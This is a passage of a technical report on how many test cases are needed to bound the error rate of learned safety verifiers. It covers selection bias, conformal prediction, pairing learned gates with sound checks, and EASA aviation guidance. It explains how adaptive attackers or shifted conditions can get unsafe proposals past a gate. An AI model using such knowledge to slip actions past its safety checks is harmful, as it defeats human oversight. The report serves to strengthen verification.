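If a verifier makes no errors on 3,000 unsafe cases, that supports an error rate below 0.1% on such cases, but not a tighter limit. That would be a good result for most classifiers, but it offers little protection against someone who keeps trying to get an unsafe case past the verifier. Safe cases don't count towards the 3,000, so if 1% of the test set is unsafe, it needs about 300,000 cases.

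To pass such a test reliably, a verifier must be considerably better than the limit. One with a true error rate of 0.01% would still make at least one error in 3,000 cases about a quarter of the time. Developers can allow for one error by using about 4,700 unsafe cases instead of 3,000, but they must decide this beforehand. If they add cases only after seeing an error, the calculation no longer holds.

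The cases must also be independent. α,β-CROWN made no errors on the 186 planted cases without average pooling, which would have suggested an error rate below 1.6%. That rate would not have applied to networks with average pooling, where α,β-CROWN accepted 10 of 20 false properties.

### Counting the cost of training and testing

A learned verifier can make each decision quickly but require a lot of testing time beforehand. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, the full safety test of a changed controller takes 410 milliseconds, and about 81% of the changes are unsafe. Finding 3,000 unsafe changes therefore requires testing about 3,700 changes, which takes 25 minutes. Finding 3 million takes almost 18 days.

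The developers could have spent that time running the full test on real proposals. If they need 3.7 million labelled changes to show that a learned gate's error rate is below one in a million, the gate saves no computing time until it has made about 3.7 million decisions. About 3 million of those decisions would be on unsafe changes, and a gate with an error rate at that limit would wrongly accept three of them on average. The same is true for any target rate, because the number of test cases needed rises as the rate falls.

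A learned gate can still be worthwhile. Many copies of a system can share one test, planted violations don't need laborious labelling, and a fast answer may be valuable even if it doesn't reduce total computing time. But each retrained gate needs a new test, so testing a gate that changes every week may never be worth the effort.

The labels take more simulation runs to collect when failures are rare. At the collision rate in Bak and Tran's equal-altitude simulations, collecting 3,000 collisions would take about 265 million runs. Their backward search finds collisions much faster, but the ones it finds are not a random sample of the collisions that would occur in service.

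### When the test is no longer a random sample

The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the verifier because of its test result. Suppose a team tests 20 verifiers on the same 3,000 unsafe cases, and each has a true false acceptance rate of 0.1%. Each verifier has about a 5% chance of accepting none of the cases, so the chance that at least one accepts none is 64%. The team can test the chosen verifier on new cases, or allow for the selection by using about 6,000 unsafe cases from the start.

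Selection continues once the verifier is in use, because the proposals may come from a person or program that is trying to pass. An attacker who learns from each rejection can succeed much sooner than the table suggests. The unsafe cases that a verifier accepts may be rare in a random sample but easy to find by searching, and no number of random cases can rule this out. Testers therefore need to attack the verifier too, and report how much effort they put into it.

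Even without an attacker, most of the proposals a verifier accepts can be unsafe when its error rate is low. Suppose only one proposal in 1,000 is safe, and the verifier accepts 50% of safe proposals and 0.1% of unsafe ones. Out of a million proposals, it accepts 500 safe ones and 999 unsafe ones, so about two thirds of those it accepts are unsafe.

Changed conditions can raise a verifier's error rate even when the verifier stays the same. Suppose it rejects every unsafe case of a common kind but accepts half of the unsafe cases of a rare kind. If the rare kind makes up 0.1% of unsafe cases in the test, the false acceptance rate is 0.05%. If its share rises to 10% in service, the rate rises to 5%. The gates in *Bounded Loops* had this problem when the team broke the work in new ways.

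### What conformal prediction can and cannot repair

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to put an error limit on any model's output, however poor the model is. It can set the safety score above which a learned verifier accepts a case. For example, the developers could score 999 unsafe cases not used in training, and the verifier would then accept a new case only if it scored higher than all 999.

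If the new case is unsafe and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 unsafe cases. It therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the highest score, which limits the false acceptance rate to 0.1%. This holds even if the scores aren't accurate probabilities and the distribution of cases is unknown.

This 0.1% is an average over possible sets of 999 cases. About 5% of such sets would give a threshold so low that the true rate exceeds 0.3%. Conformal prediction makes it legitimate to choose the threshold from the data, but anyone who wants 95% confidence in a limit of 0.1% still needs about 3,000 unsafe cases, as before.

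The method also doesn't control the true acceptance rate. If one unsafe case gets a very high score, the threshold may exclude nearly every safe case. The developers can make the threshold less sensitive to a single case by setting it at the second-highest score from 1,999 unsafe cases, which gives the same average limit.

Changed conditions and attackers break the guarantee because the new case no longer comes from the same source as the old ones. If the program can tell the known kinds of unsafe case apart, setting a separate threshold for each kind, with 999 examples of each, partly fixes this. The average limit then holds for any mixture of those kinds, but not for a new kind. Some versions adjust as conditions change, but Cao and colleagues point out that such methods give only average or long-run guarantees when monitoring a running system.

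Verification tools have begun to use conformal prediction too. NNV, a VNN-COMP entrant, has a conformal mode for networks and inputs too large for its usual analysis. A "safe" verdict from this mode is a statistical claim, so a comparison should list it separately from proofs.

### Combining a learned verifier with a sound method

A learned verifier can be used alongside the established methods. It can save time without causing false acceptances, as long as a sound method makes the final decision on every acceptance.

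| Arrangement | Guarantee that survives | Effect of a mistake by the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model orders the search, and a sound method decides | All of it | Longer search |
| The model proposes a certificate, and a checker tests it | All of it, for the modelled system | Another attempt |
| The model rejects some cases, and a sound method checks the rest | No false acceptances | Some safe cases lost |
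| The model chooses among actions that a shield allows | The shield's guarantee | Lower reward |
| The model accepts some cases, and a sound method checks the rest | Only the model's average error rate | Unsafe acceptances |
| The model decides, and a sound method rechecks a random share later | None for a single case, but a running estimate of the error rate | Unsafe acceptances until a recheck finds them |
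| Both must accept, each for a different property | The sound method's guarantee for its own property | Errors of either kind on the model's property |

Early rejection can save a lot of time. Suppose 190 of 1,000 proposed controller changes are safe, and the full test takes 410 milliseconds per change. If a trained filter rejects 80% of the unsafe changes and 5% of the safe ones, the full test runs on about 342 changes instead of 1,000 and takes 140 seconds instead of 410. The system loses about ten safe changes but accepts no unsafe ones.

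A model that rejects by finding a counterexample is better still, because running the network on the counterexample confirms that the property is false, so the model never rejects a safe case. NNV already works in a similar order, though without a trained model. It first samples inputs to look for a violation, and if it finds none, it tries to prove the property with increasingly precise methods.

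Early acceptance removes the guarantee, because every unsafe case that the model accepts skips the sound method. Randomly rechecking accepted cases can catch these errors, but slowly. If the model accepts ten unsafe cases, a program that rechecks 10% of acceptances has a 35% chance of missing all ten.

Requiring both the exact check and the learned verifier to accept is useful when only part of a rule can be checked exactly, as with the rule against emailing private information outside the company. The exact check on the recipient keeps its guarantee even if the learned verifier is wrong about the text.

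Each smoothing certificate has a small chance of being false. If a model keeps requesting new attempts on the same image until one succeeds, ten attempts with a 0.1% chance of error each could raise the chance of a false certificate to almost 1%. The operator therefore has to divide the permitted error among the attempts.

### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation regulators already have to decide what evidence a trained model needs. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, set out its expectations in the second issue of its AI Concept Paper in March 2024. Several of them match the test described here:

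- For safety-related uses, the test data must have no case in common with the training data.
- The data should represent the conditions in which the system will operate.
- If developers change the model after seeing its test results, they may need a new test set.
- Developers must assess the effect of any later compression of the model, so the evidence applies to the version in use.
- The model must not continue learning in service.

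Applicants define the acceptable levels of performance themselves, depending on the use, and connect the results to the safety assessment of the whole system.

EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse a model could perform in service than in development. Statistical theory provides such limits, but for large networks they are often too loose to be useful. One formula in the Concept Paper depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit. With a VC dimension of 10,000 and a million training examples, the formula gives a limit of about 23 percentage points. Reducing that limit to 0.1 points would take about 170 billion examples. EASA therefore suggests limits based on a large separate test set, so the sample sizes above apply here too.

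The rules are still developing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning. ED-324, an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft systems, is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG 114* page lists 31 December 2026 as its target publication date.

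Under EASA (2026), an AI tool that an approved aviation organisation uses in its work may need no formal qualification if something independent fully verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. This favours combining a learned model with a verifier, because a model that only orders the verifier's search could face much lighter requirements than one whose acceptances nobody checks.
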